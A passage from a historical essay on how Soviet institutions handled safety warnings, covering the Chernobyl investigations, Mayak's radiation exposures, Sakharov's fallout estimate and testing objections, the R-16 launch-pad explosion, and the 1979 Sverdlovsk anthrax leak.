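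Some Western nuclear professionals had an interest in the conclusion that human error caused the accident. Michael Long, who interviewed Steinberg, writes that they needed to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries. They stressed the differences between the RBMK and their own reactors, but also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. Rudolf Schulten, a West German nuclear scientist, told Time that the accident was mainly due to human error, but that no Western country would accept the reactor's approach to safety.

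The Soviet delegation in Vienna left out the control rod fault, but the data it released eventually led foreign analysts to it. The figures showed that just before the explosion the reactor was producing most of its power near the top and bottom of the core. Fuel there had burned up less than fuel in the middle, so steam should have had a weaker effect on it. When some analysts included this weaker effect in their models, the calculated power rose too slowly to match the published record. They looked for something else that could have added reactivity, and in late 1986 or 1987 some of them publicly proposed the control rods.

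### Repairs to the other reactors

While officials were publicly blaming the operators, engineers were modifying all the other RBMKs. Within weeks they introduced extra absorbers and higher rod margins. They also began moving from fuel with 2 per cent uranium-235 to fuel with 2.4 per cent, to make up for the neutrons lost to the absorbers. Together, the absorbers and a normal margin of 43 to 48 rods cut the reactivity added by losing all the water from about +5 beta to about +1 beta, where one beta is the threshold for a runaway.

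The engineers also replaced the control rods with a design that left no column of water underneath, and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They then added a separate emergency system of 24 rods, which move through gas instead of water. Tests at the Ignalina and Leningrad plants in 1987 and 1988 showed that these rods removed more than 2 beta of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds.

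By a rough calculation, the repairs allowed the shutdown system to offset the effect of complete boiling. Before the accident, complete boiling could add 5 beta of reactivity, and with a margin of 15 rods the shutdown system removed less than 1 beta in its first six seconds, which left reactivity at least 4 beta above zero. After the repairs, boiling could add about 1 beta and the fast rods removed at least 2, bringing the total below zero within 2.5 seconds. Soviet experts had written in the document for Vienna that the large number of rods made up for their slowness, but the decision to build the fast system suggests that Soviet engineers did not accept this.

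Other changes dealt with the control room. Operators now had a numerical display of the rod margin, and a two-key system made it harder to switch off emergency protection. The rules set 700 megawatts as the lowest power level for steady operation.

The repairs are the best evidence from Chernobyl that a Soviet programme could learn from a fault without disclosing it. The government announced much of the work, including the new rods, but withheld the reason for changing them, and therefore the main evidence in the operators' favour. The repairs also cost money and reduced output, so the programme was doing more than protecting its image.

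The secrecy limited what anyone else could confirm. INSAG repeatedly introduced items in the IAEA's list of repairs with "INSAG has been told" or "INSAG has been informed". Steinberg warned that nobody had ever tested by experiment the claim that one later improvement would release steam safely if nine fuel tubes burst at once.

The repairs also undermined the official story that operators alone had caused the accident. Steinberg and his colleagues noticed that, if this were true, there was little reason to redesign the rods and install a new shutdown system in every reactor. He used this argument, among others, to get the case reopened in 1989.

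### The trial and Legasov's death

In July 1987 a Soviet court in the town of Chernobyl convicted six men. Bryukhanov, the chief engineer Nikolai Fomin and Dyatlov each received ten years in a labour camp. The shift director received five years, the chief of the reactor three, and a local inspector from the nuclear regulator two. Prosecutors had closed the cases against three other employees because they had died. No designer stood trial. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect abroad only about two months after the verdict.

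Steinberg's commission later contrasted this with the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States. One of the operators there, E. R. Frederick, made wrong decisions but was not prosecuted, and afterwards wrote openly about the two decisions he most wished he could change. Dyatlov, who had been in custody since December 1986, wrote to the head of the IAEA in 1987 to dispute the agency's account of how the water had boiled. His objections were easier to ignore, even where he was right, because he was a convicted man arguing for his own innocence.

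Legasov became more critical of the nuclear industry after Vienna. In taped memoirs, he described poor workmanship and complacency about safety, and attributed the accident to decades of bad economic management. He died by suicide in April 1988, a day after the second anniversary of the explosion, and Pravda published part of the memoirs the following month.

### The Steinberg commission

Steinberg had been in charge of restarting Chernobyl's surviving reactors before he joined the regulator in Moscow. In 1989 he told its chairman, Vadim Malyshev, that he and his colleagues had evidence against the Vienna account. One of the regulator's own inspectors, Alexander Yadrikhinsky, had separately concluded that the designers had flagrantly broken the safety rules. Malyshev agreed to a new investigation but warned that it would have to rest entirely on verified information because it could have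 serious political consequences. He set up the commission in February 1990.

The managers of the Kurchatov Institute and of NIKIET, the reactor's design institute, refused to give the commission the recorded data from the accident, so it got the data elsewhere. The deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court let its members use the evidence from the criminal case, which the court kept in a separate room because the papers were radioactive. Georgiy Kopchinsky, who headed the Council of Ministers' atomic energy department, could not officially support the inquiry but telephoned managers and asked them not to obstruct it. Many specialists inside Medium Machine Building also helped, and Steinberg credits them with most of the important calculations.

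The commission compared the design and the operators' actions with the rules in force at the time. It confirmed that the staff had committed four violations. They had run the reactor with too few control rods in the core, disconnected the emergency cooling system, left a water-level alarm at the wrong setting and pumped too much water through some of the pumps. Only the first clearly contributed to the disaster. Several other actions alleged to be violations, such as using all eight pumps, had not broken any rule.

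The commission listed many articles of the safety regulations that the design violated. It also cited psychologists who had compared Chernobyl's staff with those of other nuclear plants and found them no better or worse. This suggests that a typical crew could have destroyed the reactor, so replacing the crew would not make the other reactors safe.

The report's opening summary still attributes the start of the accident to "erroneous actions on the part of the operating personnel" and its scale to the reactor's design, which is close to what Gorbachev said in July 1986. The commission's main contribution was to show in detail which accusations were false and which design rules the institutes had broken, and to make the evidence available to foreign experts.

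Steinberg obviously sympathised with his former colleagues at Chernobyl, but the institutes he criticised came to similar conclusions. In 1991 a working group chaired by Abagyan, with representatives of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute, named the void effect and the rod design as the main factors in how the accident developed. The IAEA printed both reports as annexes to INSAG-7.

### INSAG-7 and Dyatlov's objections

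INSAG-7, published in 1992, moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and the Soviet system of regulation. It called the long failure to correct the rod fault "reprehensible" and said that INSAG's first report, INSAG-1, would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the fault. But INSAG did not withdraw the first report, and it still considered critical actions by the operators "most ill judged".

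Dyatlov replied in 1995 that INSAG's account still indicted people who had followed the rules they were given. He had been in the control room, and wrote that the operator pressed the shutdown button calmly because the work was finished. He argued that pressing the button caused the explosion, a view Steinberg later shared. INSAG had written only that the control rods were probably a decisive contributory factor.

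Dyatlov also used arithmetic to dispute the importance of the low rod margin. According to a Russian study he cited, a change of 25 rods altered the void effect by 0.5 per cent. The operators had let the margin fall from the permitted 15 rods to 8, so their contribution was

7 / 25 × 0.5 per cent = 0.14 per cent

against an existing void effect of 2.5 to 3 per cent. The calculation supports his claim that the reactor was already dangerous within the rules. But it covers only the steam, and a low margin also weakened the shutdown system. Dyatlov's answer was that no sound reactor needs a minimum number of rods in the core for its emergency brake to work.

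He added that operators had seen warnings of the fault without recognising them. After earlier shutdowns, alarms had sometimes signalled that the power was too high or rising too fast, but the staff took these for false alarms because they could not explain them. In its report, the commission similarly criticised the power ministry for failing to investigate unusual alarms after shutdowns. This was a failure at the first of the four steps, noticing.

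Dyatlov also objected to INSAG's advisers. They included Abagyan and Sidorenko, who had held senior positions in the Soviet nuclear industry and its regulator, and he thought they were protecting themselves. But he praised the factual material in the two Soviet annexes as accurate and valuable.

INSAG's position is strongest on how the staff ran the test. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts, but they went ahead at 200 without analysing the change. Dyatlov said that he had written 700 into the plan for an unrelated valve check, and that 200 was enough for the test. That may be true, but it does not address INSAG's point that a crew should halt a test when the reactor is no longer in the state they planned for. INSAG also argued that almost all the control rods were so far out that even well-designed ones could not have stopped the reactor quickly.

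INSAG also had some reason to be cautious about the button's role. Three Soviet computer models gave power surges from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms that sounded three seconds after the operator pressed the button. Dyatlov replied that the instruments recorded only whole seconds, so the real interval could have been nearly four seconds. The annexes mostly support him on the rules and the reactor's faults, but INSAG has the stronger case on the decision to continue the test.

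### Why the official account changed

Time alone does not explain the revision. The Kurchatov Institute had identified the correct accident scenario by June 1986, and foreign analysts proposed it soon afterwards. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect at a conference in autumn 1987, but the official Soviet paper there still confirmed the old account. Later computer models improved the details, but the facts that cleared the operators of several charges had been in the rulebooks all along.

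Political opening mattered more, though it came slowly even under Gorbachev. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) describes how the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov complained to Gorbachev in November 1988 that officials were obstructing publication of a nuclear engineer's book about Chernobyl. A former member of the Soviet parliament recalled in The Moscow Times (2011) that the party at first refused deputies access to its secret Chernobyl papers and released them only in 1991. By then a court official could open the criminal files to a regulator without asking the ministry that had built the reactor.

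An instruction from the Soviet leadership to be honest had not been enough in 1986, when the institutes that had designed the reactor also prepared the evidence for Vienna. In 1990, by contrast, people with operating experience worked for a regulator outside Medium Machine Building and had the authority to investigate and a personal reason to do so. They probably could not have completed their investigation under an earlier Soviet leader. Without them, though, the political opening might have produced only more criticism in the press, since few journalists could have compared a reactor's design with the safety code article by article.

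## Soviet bomb and missile programmes

The ministry that developed Chernobyl's reactor also ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. A few of the programme's scientists could raise objections with the head of the government in person, while plant workers could raise them with a foreman or a doctor. Villagers living near the plants usually did not know they had any reason to object.

### The Mayak plutonium plant

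Mayak, in the southern Urals, began making plutonium for the first Soviet atomic bombs in 1948. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the bomb project for Stalin, had the plant built in secret and in a great hurry. Its employees lived in a closed city a few kilometres away.

*Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* puts the early workers' average external radiation dose at about 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953, roughly ten times the yearly average that international guidelines now allow. (A gray is one joule of radiation energy per kilogram of tissue.) Some accumulated as much as 10 grays over their careers, and half that amount, received all at once, is often fatal.

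*Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers* reports that the plant issued film badges as soon as it started up, so managers had figures for these doses. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the exposures to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. This explanation is more convincing for plutonium dust than for gamma rays. A film badge cannot register plutonium in the lungs, and the plant began testing workers' urine for it only in the 1960s. But supervisors could read the gamma doses off the badges, and average doses still stayed very high for five years.

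Mayak's workers received more external radiation on average than the Japanese atomic bomb survivors in the main long-term study. The American plutonium plant at Hanford also worked in secret and to urgent deadlines, but its workers received much smaller doses than Mayak's, so secrecy and haste cannot explain the whole difference. Inexperience and postwar poverty probably explain some of it, as does the fact that nobody at Mayak could refuse Beria's schedule.

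Conditions did improve. Doctors at the plant, among them Angelina Guskova, diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in many workers and had them moved to cleaner jobs. Guskova later became one of the country's leading specialists in radiation medicine, so reporting bad news inside the closed city did not end her career. Gamma doses fell after 1953. Workers had no respirators until 1958, but *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers* reports that better hygiene greatly reduced their exposure to plutonium after that. People with the power to reduce the danger did learn of it, but they took five to ten years to act, and the country already had nuclear weapons by then.

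People outside the plant fared worse. Mayak poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers used for drinking and cooking. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* puts the total at 76 million cubic metres, containing 2.75 million curies, with 95 per cent of the radioactivity entering the river between March 1950 and November 1951. That averages about 4,000 curies a day. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* reports that about 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream in 1950.

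Specialists from the project surveyed the Techa river in 1951, and the plant then diverted most of the waste to a small lake. Officials later banned villagers from using the river and moved many of them away, but did not tell them what was in the water. Families who had always drunk from the river and saw nothing wrong with the water therefore had little reason to obey.

On 29 September 1957 a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded at Mayak after its cooling system failed. Fallout settled on a long strip of countryside to the north-east. The authorities evacuated the nearest villages within about ten days and others only months later, moving between 10,000 and 12,000 people in all. They did not explain why, and a regional newspaper attributed the strange glow in the sky to the northern lights. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile, described the accident in a British magazine in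 1976, and the Soviet government confirmed it in 1989.

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had collected reports of the explosion for years, but said nothing publicly until 1977, when it released documents in response to a freedom of information request. Critics suspected it of protecting the American nuclear industry, though it may have been protecting its sources. People living near Hanford had to wait until 1986 for the papers that showed how much radioactivity the plant had released into the air and the Columbia River. Both weapons programmes failed to inform residents, but the American papers came out partly because citizens and journalists could demand them, which people living on the Techa could not do.

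### Kurchatov's warning of 1954

In March 1954, a year after Stalin's death, four senior scientists of the bomb project, including its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible anywhere on Earth. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe what happened to the text in a 1994 article in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin*.

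The scientists wrote it as an article for publication, with help from Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister of Medium Machine Building. On 1 April Malyshev sent it to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, with copies to the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. He suggested publishing it under the names of other scientists who were well known abroad and did not work on weapons.

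The scientists' article was never published. It implied that nobody would win a future war, whereas Party doctrine held that socialism would. Malenkov had already said in a speech on 12 March that a war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilisation, possibly because he had heard the scientists' argument early. His rivals used the remark against him, and he had to retract it the following month. At a party meeting in January 1955, Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everybody was going to die. "It would be better to supply everyone with coffins now," he said. Malenkov lost the premiership soon afterwards.

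Khrushchev then adopted much the same view, and in 1956 a party congress dropped the doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok infer that the scientists' warning had reached Soviet leaders. It may have, but they could have learned the same thing elsewhere. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a bomb three times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and the fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. President Eisenhower and the head of the American atomic agency discussed the danger at press conferences that month.

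The article was also useful to the government, which helps explain why a minister was willing to sponsor it. Much of it attacked Eisenhower's proposal for an international pool of nuclear material, arguing that civilian power stations would produce plutonium for more bombs. This argument against the Americans does not diminish the warning, but it made the warning easier to send to superiors, and Kurchatov kept his post.

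### Sakharov's estimate of deaths from fallout

Kurchatov used the same approach in 1957, when American weapons designers were promoting a "clean" hydrogen bomb that would leave little radioactive debris. He asked Andrei Sakharov, one of the inventors of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, to write an article against it. Sakharov took the matter more seriously than a propaganda exercise required, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*.

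Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, started from the fact that every hydrogen bomb, even a "clean" one, releases neutrons. Nitrogen in the air captures these neutrons and turns into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that lasts for thousands of years and enters all living things.

To find the dose, he used the carbon-14 that cosmic rays produce naturally. Physicists knew how many neutrons cosmic rays create each second over the whole Earth, about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, and how many carbon-14 atoms decay each second in a gram of natural carbon, about 0.25. Dividing the second number by the first gives the number of decays that each new atom will eventually cause in every gram of carbon in circulation, about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. A one-megaton explosion releases 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, so it causes

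2.25 × 10²⁶ × 2 × 10⁻²⁰ = 4.5 million decays per gram of carbon

spread over thousands of years. Sakharov took the body to be 18 per cent carbon and arrived at a total dose of 0.00075 roentgen, an older unit of radiation exposure.

He then needed the harm per roentgen. About 2 per cent of children were born with hereditary diseases, and he attributed 5 per cent of these to the 10 roentgens that people receive from nature over a lifetime. The risk was therefore

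0.02 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.0001 per roentgen

He tripled this to 0.0003 to include cancer and other effects. Assuming a future world population of 30 billion, one megaton would claim

0.00075 × 30 billion × 0.0003 ≈ 6,750 victims

Sakharov rounded at an earlier step and published a figure of 6,600 victims for a one-megaton explosion. Radioactive strontium and caesium from the same explosion raised the figure by about half, to 10,000. He thought all tests up to then totalled 50 megatons, which meant 500,000 victims.

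Sakharov's estimate has held up well, partly by luck. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022), von Hippel scaled the carbon-14 part of it to all 440 megatons exploded in the atmosphere and got about 3 million people seriously affected. Modern estimates of dose and risk give between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Sakharov assumed too large a future population and too low a cancer risk, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

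Sakharov's figure is often quoted as deaths per megaton, but it includes nonfatal illnesses. It also rests on the assumption, still standard, that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Counting cases will never confirm the number, because the extra cancers are far too few to detect among all the others. Sakharov saw this as a moral problem because nobody could be held accountable for untraceable deaths.

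### What Khrushchev accepted and refused

Khrushchev personally approved publishing Sakharov's paper and a popular version for foreign readers. Kurchatov discussed the two articles with Khrushchev twice and passed on some minor changes. The Soviet Union had announced a halt to its own tests on 31 March 1958, so an article blaming every test for thousands of victims supported its policy.

By September the government was preparing to test again. Sakharov asked Kurchatov to propose delaying the tests for at least a year so that designers could adapt the new weapons to enter service untested. He also wanted more money for computers, so that calculations could replace some tests. Kurchatov was ill, but he flew to the Crimea to present the proposals to Khrushchev, who was on holiday there. In a page of his memoirs reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), Sakharov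 writes that Khrushchev rejected them and that, from what Sakharov heard, Khrushchev no longer trusted Kurchatov. The tests took place a couple of months later.

In July 1961, after another pause in testing, Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists and officials in the Kremlin that tests would resume. Only Sakharov openly objected, arguing that the tests would bring little technical benefit and would damage international security. Khrushchev answered in front of everyone that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. According to the website sakharov.space, he also said, "don't try to tell us what to do or how to behave".

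Sakharov obeyed and helped prepare the tests. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, a 50-megaton device developed under his direction. By his own figure for carbon-14, it would eventually claim 330,000 victims. He kept his standing after the rebuke. At a Kremlin banquet in 1962, according to the London Review of Books' *Patriotic Work*, he sat between Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev, who hugged him in front of the Soviet leadership.

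In September 1962 Sakharov tried to stop another test, which he considered technically pointless, and failed. He later called this the most terrible lesson of his life. In 1961 he could still suppose that Khrushchev knew something about foreign affairs that he did not, but the 1962 test was a technical matter within his own field, and his advice made no difference.

Sakharov's last major request was that the leadership accept a test ban that exempted underground tests. Negotiations had stalled over how many inspections of suspicious underground tremors each side would allow. The leadership agreed, and in 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a ban. Sakharov most likely reminded Soviet leaders of an available compromise when they wanted one, although the American Institute of Physics credits him with persuading them. The proposal was American, the Cuban missile crisis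 had frightened both sides, and Soviet tests since 1958 had already totalled 236 megatons.

| Request | Government's position at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1954: publish the warning about hydrogen bombs | Leaders divided, with the issue part of a power struggle | Refused |
| Early 1958: publish the fallout estimate | Had just halted its own tests | Approved |
| September 1958: postpone new tests | Preparing to resume | Refused |
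| July 1961: keep the pause in testing | Had already decided to resume | Refused |
| September 1962: cancel an unnecessary test | In the middle of a large test series | Refused |
| 1963: accept a ban that allows underground tests | Looking for an agreement | Accepted |

Both successful requests suited what the government already wanted. This evidence is not enough to support the channelling claim, since a channel that carries only welcome advice does little for safety. Still, the people who refused the other requests had heard the argument, and none of the refusals led to an arrest or dismissal.

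### The R-16 explosion

In the missile programme, by contrast, the most powerful official was at the launch site, a few metres from the hazard, and his presence made it harder for anyone to object.

In the autumn of 1960 Khrushchev boasted at the United Nations that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. But the R-7 had proved disappointing as a weapon, and its intended replacement, the R-16, had not yet flown. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* gives a detailed account of what followed. The R-16's designer, Mikhail Yangel, and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, wanted to launch it before 7 November, the anniversary of the revolution. Nedelin also chaired the commission that supervised the tests, so the missile's future user decided whether it was safe to launch.

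On 23 October, crews at the Tyuratam range in Kazakhstan fuelled the rocket with chemicals that ignite on contact with each other. They found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers judged acceptable. Then a faulty control panel burst the wrong set of membranes, which let fuel into the pipes to the first-stage engines. After that, the rocket could stand fuelled for only two days. The crews had no procedure for draining it, and the corrosive fuel would have left it unusable for another attempt.

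General Konstantin Gerchik, the head of the range, later said that his team had proposed draining the fuel anyway and removing the rocket, but that their superiors refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that there would be no time for such things in a nuclear war. Gerchik was responsible for safety at the range, so he had an interest in showing that he had objected. But it is plausible that he was powerless. The rules required everyone without an essential task to leave during fuelling, and neither he nor the officer in charge of the tests felt able to enforce this on Nedelin, their commander.

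Technicians spent the next day repairing the fuelled rocket. After another delay Nedelin drove to the pad to find out what was happening, and his subordinates followed. Someone brought him a chair, and he sat 15 to 20 metres from the rocket. Witnesses recalled that the Kremlin called at least twice that day to ask when the rocket would fly.

The crew were doing several operations at once to save time. They had already switched on the rocket's batteries when they noticed that a device for triggering events in flight was in the wrong position. At 18:45, half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset it. As the device turned, it signalled the second-stage engine to start, and the flame burned through the full fuel tank below.

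Marshal Nedelin died, along with many of the engineers and soldiers around the rocket. Yangel survived because he had gone to a shelter for a cigarette. According to the memoirs of Boris Chertok, a rocket engineer, two colleagues went with him, hoping to persuade him to postpone the launch. Specialists were evidently worried, but they chose to approach Yangel privately during a break rather than object in front of the marshal.

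The official count of 92 dead stayed in a secret party file until the 1990s. Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) gives 126 and notes that estimates range from 92 to 165. Secrecy may have added to the toll, because officials at first refused to tell the local hospital which chemicals had poisoned the survivors and relented only after doctors asked several times.

Siddiqi names Yangel as head of the investigation. RussianSpaceWeb says that Khrushchev sent Brezhnev with a group of experts from the party's defence department, the armed forces and the missile industry. Brezhnev told the staff at the range that the commission would punish nobody, because the guilty had already been punished. The commission found that the control system had a design fault and that the managers had been overconfident. It called for more tests of that system, a review of the order of pre-launch steps, and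 better safety measures.

This lenient response was more useful than the Chernobyl trial, but it also protected the people who had set the deadline, and the commission could not criticise telephone calls from the Kremlin. The commission wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and the tests resumed in November, but the next R-16 did not fly until February 1961. By contrast, when the United States lost the space shuttle Challenger, the public saw the explosion and the inquiry took evidence in the open.

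Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in an air crash. Officials advised the other victims' families to tell the same story. According to The Space Review, the CIA knew of no such crash and had pieced together much of what had happened by 1965. Soviet readers first learned about the explosion from the magazine Ogonyok in 1989.

Sergei Korolev, who ran the rival design bureau, asked for more openness soon afterwards. In December 1960 he lost one test spacecraft with two dogs aboard, and another failed to reach orbit. Siddiqi writes that Korolev pleaded for an announcement of the second failure and that the commission in charge refused. However, the same officials postponed the first human spaceflight and required two successful automatic flights beforehand. They could delay a prestigious project on technical advice, as long as they did not have to tell outsiders why.

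### The limits of access to leaders

Elite scientists fit the channelling claim better than anyone else in the Soviet record so far. They wrote down their concerns, leaders read or heard them, and they kept their positions even after a public humiliation. Sakharov continued to use official channels for years after he was rebuked in 1961, including in 1962 and 1963, although von Hippel, introducing a 1990 reprint of Sakharov's paper, wrote that the rebuke ended his faith in them. Sakharov lost his job only when he went outside those channels.

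In July 1968 a Dutch newspaper published an essay by Sakharov on peace and intellectual freedom. *Sakharov*, an extract from his memoirs printed in Time magazine, recounts that he heard the news on foreign radio and told Yuli Khariton, the laboratory's scientific head, the next morning. Sakharov left for Moscow two hours later and never entered his office again. A few weeks afterwards Khariton told him that the minister, Efim Slavsky, opposed his return. Slavsky had known Sakharov's views on testing for years, but now foreigners could read Sakharov's work.

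Access to Khrushchev also depended on personal connections and standing. Sakharov first reached him through Kurchatov, and one unwelcome visit apparently damaged Kurchatov's influence for the rest of his life. An engineer with the same calculations as Sakharov but without his honours would have had nobody to send them to. No office or rule obliged Khrushchev to answer Sakharov or Kurchatov, and no regulator could stop a test while he considered their figures.

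The surviving evidence probably makes access look wider than it was. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, writes in the Wilson Center's bulletin that the scientists' memoirs are a crucial source, but that the scientists recall events selectively and tend to inflate their own roles. The project was also so compartmentalised that very few people had an overall view. Prominent physicists wrote memoirs, while Mayak's early workers are known mostly from their dose records.

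Soviet leaders depended on the same few people for information about the programme's effects on the public. On the day of the 50-megaton test, Slavsky and a marshal telegraphed Khrushchev that the safety of nearby inhabitants had been assured. Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, who worked on the bomb, write that the blast destroyed wooden houses hundreds of kilometres away and tore the roofs off stone ones. Slavsky had watched from an aircraft and may not have heard about the houses when he signed the telegram.

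## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and the Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union's biological weapons were secret, like its bombs and missiles, but they were also prohibited by treaty. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans making or stockpiling such weapons. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals, accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The army did not tell the city's doctors the cause, and the government denied the cause to the rest of the world for more than a decade.

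### The story about meat

Anthrax mainly affects livestock, and it had occurred in the Sverdlovsk region since before the revolution. The authorities told residents that the victims had eaten infected meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes posters warning against uninspected meat and checkpoints where officials burned any such meat they found in vehicles arriving from the south. In *Biohazard* (1999), Ken Alibek writes that KGB officers posing as doctors took false death certificates to the victims' families, and that several black-market traders went to prison for selling the meat. Alibek was a deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian branch of the weapons programme, before he defected to the United States in 1992.

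Foreigners heard the same explanation, but the details changed. In June 1980 the official news agency announced that local hospitals had treated all the patients successfully. In 1988 Soviet physicians visiting the United States reported 96 cases and 64 deaths.

### Mapping the victims

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but the local pathologists who performed the autopsies had kept notes and tissue samples, and they published their findings after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that this material showed the victims had inhaled the spores, which infected meat could not explain.

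Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk since the 1980s and took a team there in June 1992. The team started from a list of 68 dead, which officials had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man, which gave 66 deaths. They also found 11 survivors.

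They knew the home and workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Of the 66, 57 had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from the military plant, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip, bringing the total to 60. If meat sold throughout the city had caused the outbreak, only about 7 of the 66 would have been expected in the strip, even if a tenth of the city's population had spent its days there.

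A single local trader could still have produced such a cluster. However, five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19 that week. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home every evening. Airport weather records show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday, but in fewer than 2 per cent of the reports for the rest of April. The strip, if extended into the countryside, passes six villages where livestock died of anthrax, the farthest 50 kilometres away. The first recorded human illness began on 4 April, and the first confirmed animal deaths came on 5 April.

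Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April. A Russian official had objected that a leak there should have made far more people ill close to the plant than farther away. Meselson's team answered that a cloud widens as it drifts, so it can reach more people even as it thins. Their data are weakest near the source because they interviewed no one inside Compound 19. They could not explain why no patient was younger than 24 or what had caused the release.

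### The missing filter

Alibek attributes the leak to a missing exhaust filter. He writes that a technician removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note for the supervisor, who did not copy it into the logbook. The next shift's manager checked the logbook, found nothing unusual and started the machines. When a worker noticed hours later that the filter was missing, the supervisor on duty stopped production at once. Several senior officers learned of the mistake that night, but nobody told the city or the Ministry of Defence in Moscow.

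If this account is right, workers twice noticed the hazard and reported it within the plant. The first report got lost between shifts, a mistake that could happen in any factory. The second led to immediate action at the plant, but the news went no further until people began to die. Moscow then learned of the supervisor's lapse, and the general in charge of the army's biological weapons flew to Sverdlovsk about a week after the accident.

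Alibek was working in Siberia in 1979 and heard all this from others, and some of it is clearly wrong. He dates the accident to Friday 30 March and suspects the KGB of altering the medical records to make it look later. But the reservists did not arrive until 2 April, and one family had diary notes to prove it. He also writes that nearly all the night shift at a neighbouring ceramics factory died within a week, but Meselson's team counted 18 patients among about 1,500 daytime employees. In his book, Alibek says the plant ran without the filter for several hours, but in PBS Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* he says it was an hour and a half at most.

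Later publications, such as Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, also blame missing filters, but they may depend on Alibek or on the people he talked to. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who published the fullest history of the programme in 2012, had no access to its files either. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that all the Soviet documents remain classified and that the military officers who ran the programme have only denied it. Historians rely mostly on Biopreparat employees, who heard some of what they know informally from army scientists. Their accounts can confirm that the plant belonged to a weapons programme, but not who reported what on the day of the accident.

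### Nine days without a warning

Doctors used laboratory tests to identify anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. According to the dates in the 1994 study, at least 14 people had died before that day. On 12 April medical teams began sending suspected cases to one hospital, and they gave antibiotics to patients' households. A later vaccination campaign reached about 80 per cent of the 59,000 eligible people.

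At least 27 of the 66 people who died first fell ill on 12 April or later. Antibiotics work best before symptoms appear, so a warning from the plant on 2 April would have given doctors ten days or more to reach these people, though nobody can say how many would have lived. Without that warning, the doctors did not know that the anthrax had spread through the air or which neighbourhoods lay downwind, and they spent some of their effort searching for contaminated meat.

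Boris Yeltsin, then the region's Communist Party chief, also struggled to get information. According to a military official whom Alibek cites, Yeltsin demanded entry to Compound 19, but the guards turned him away on the orders of the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov. Yeltsin also had workers wash roofs and trees, which Alibek blames for spreading the spores again and turning an emergency into a small epidemic. Meselson's team thought that spores stirred up again after the release had infected few people, if any, through the lungs. The late deaths, which puzzled the generals, fit a single release followed by a long incubation in some victims.

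### Safety changes inside the programme

After the accident, party leaders suspended production at Sverdlovsk. In 1981 Leonid Brezhnev signed a secret decree moving it to Stepnogorsk, a remote site in Kazakhstan, although the army had lobbied to restart the old plant. Alibek, who became director at Stepnogorsk, says he applied some of the lessons of Sverdlovsk to the plants under his control, but he does not give details in his account of the accident.

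He learned those lessons through gossip. Within a year every senior Biopreparat official knew that something terrible had happened, but nobody had officially told them. The Chernobyl rod fault was handled better, because the chief designer at least wrote to every plant about it. Even the army's new biological weapons commander seems not to have understood the lessons of Sverdlovsk. On a tour of a Biopreparat plant in 1981, he joked about the amount of protective glass. A party official replied that with more of it, the commander might have avoided "what happened at Sverdlovsk".

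The supervisor who had failed to log the missing filter was apparently spared prison, unlike the meat traders. He kept working in the programme and transferred to Stepnogorsk, where Alibek met him in 1984. The supervisor's hands trembled when a colleague mentioned the accident.

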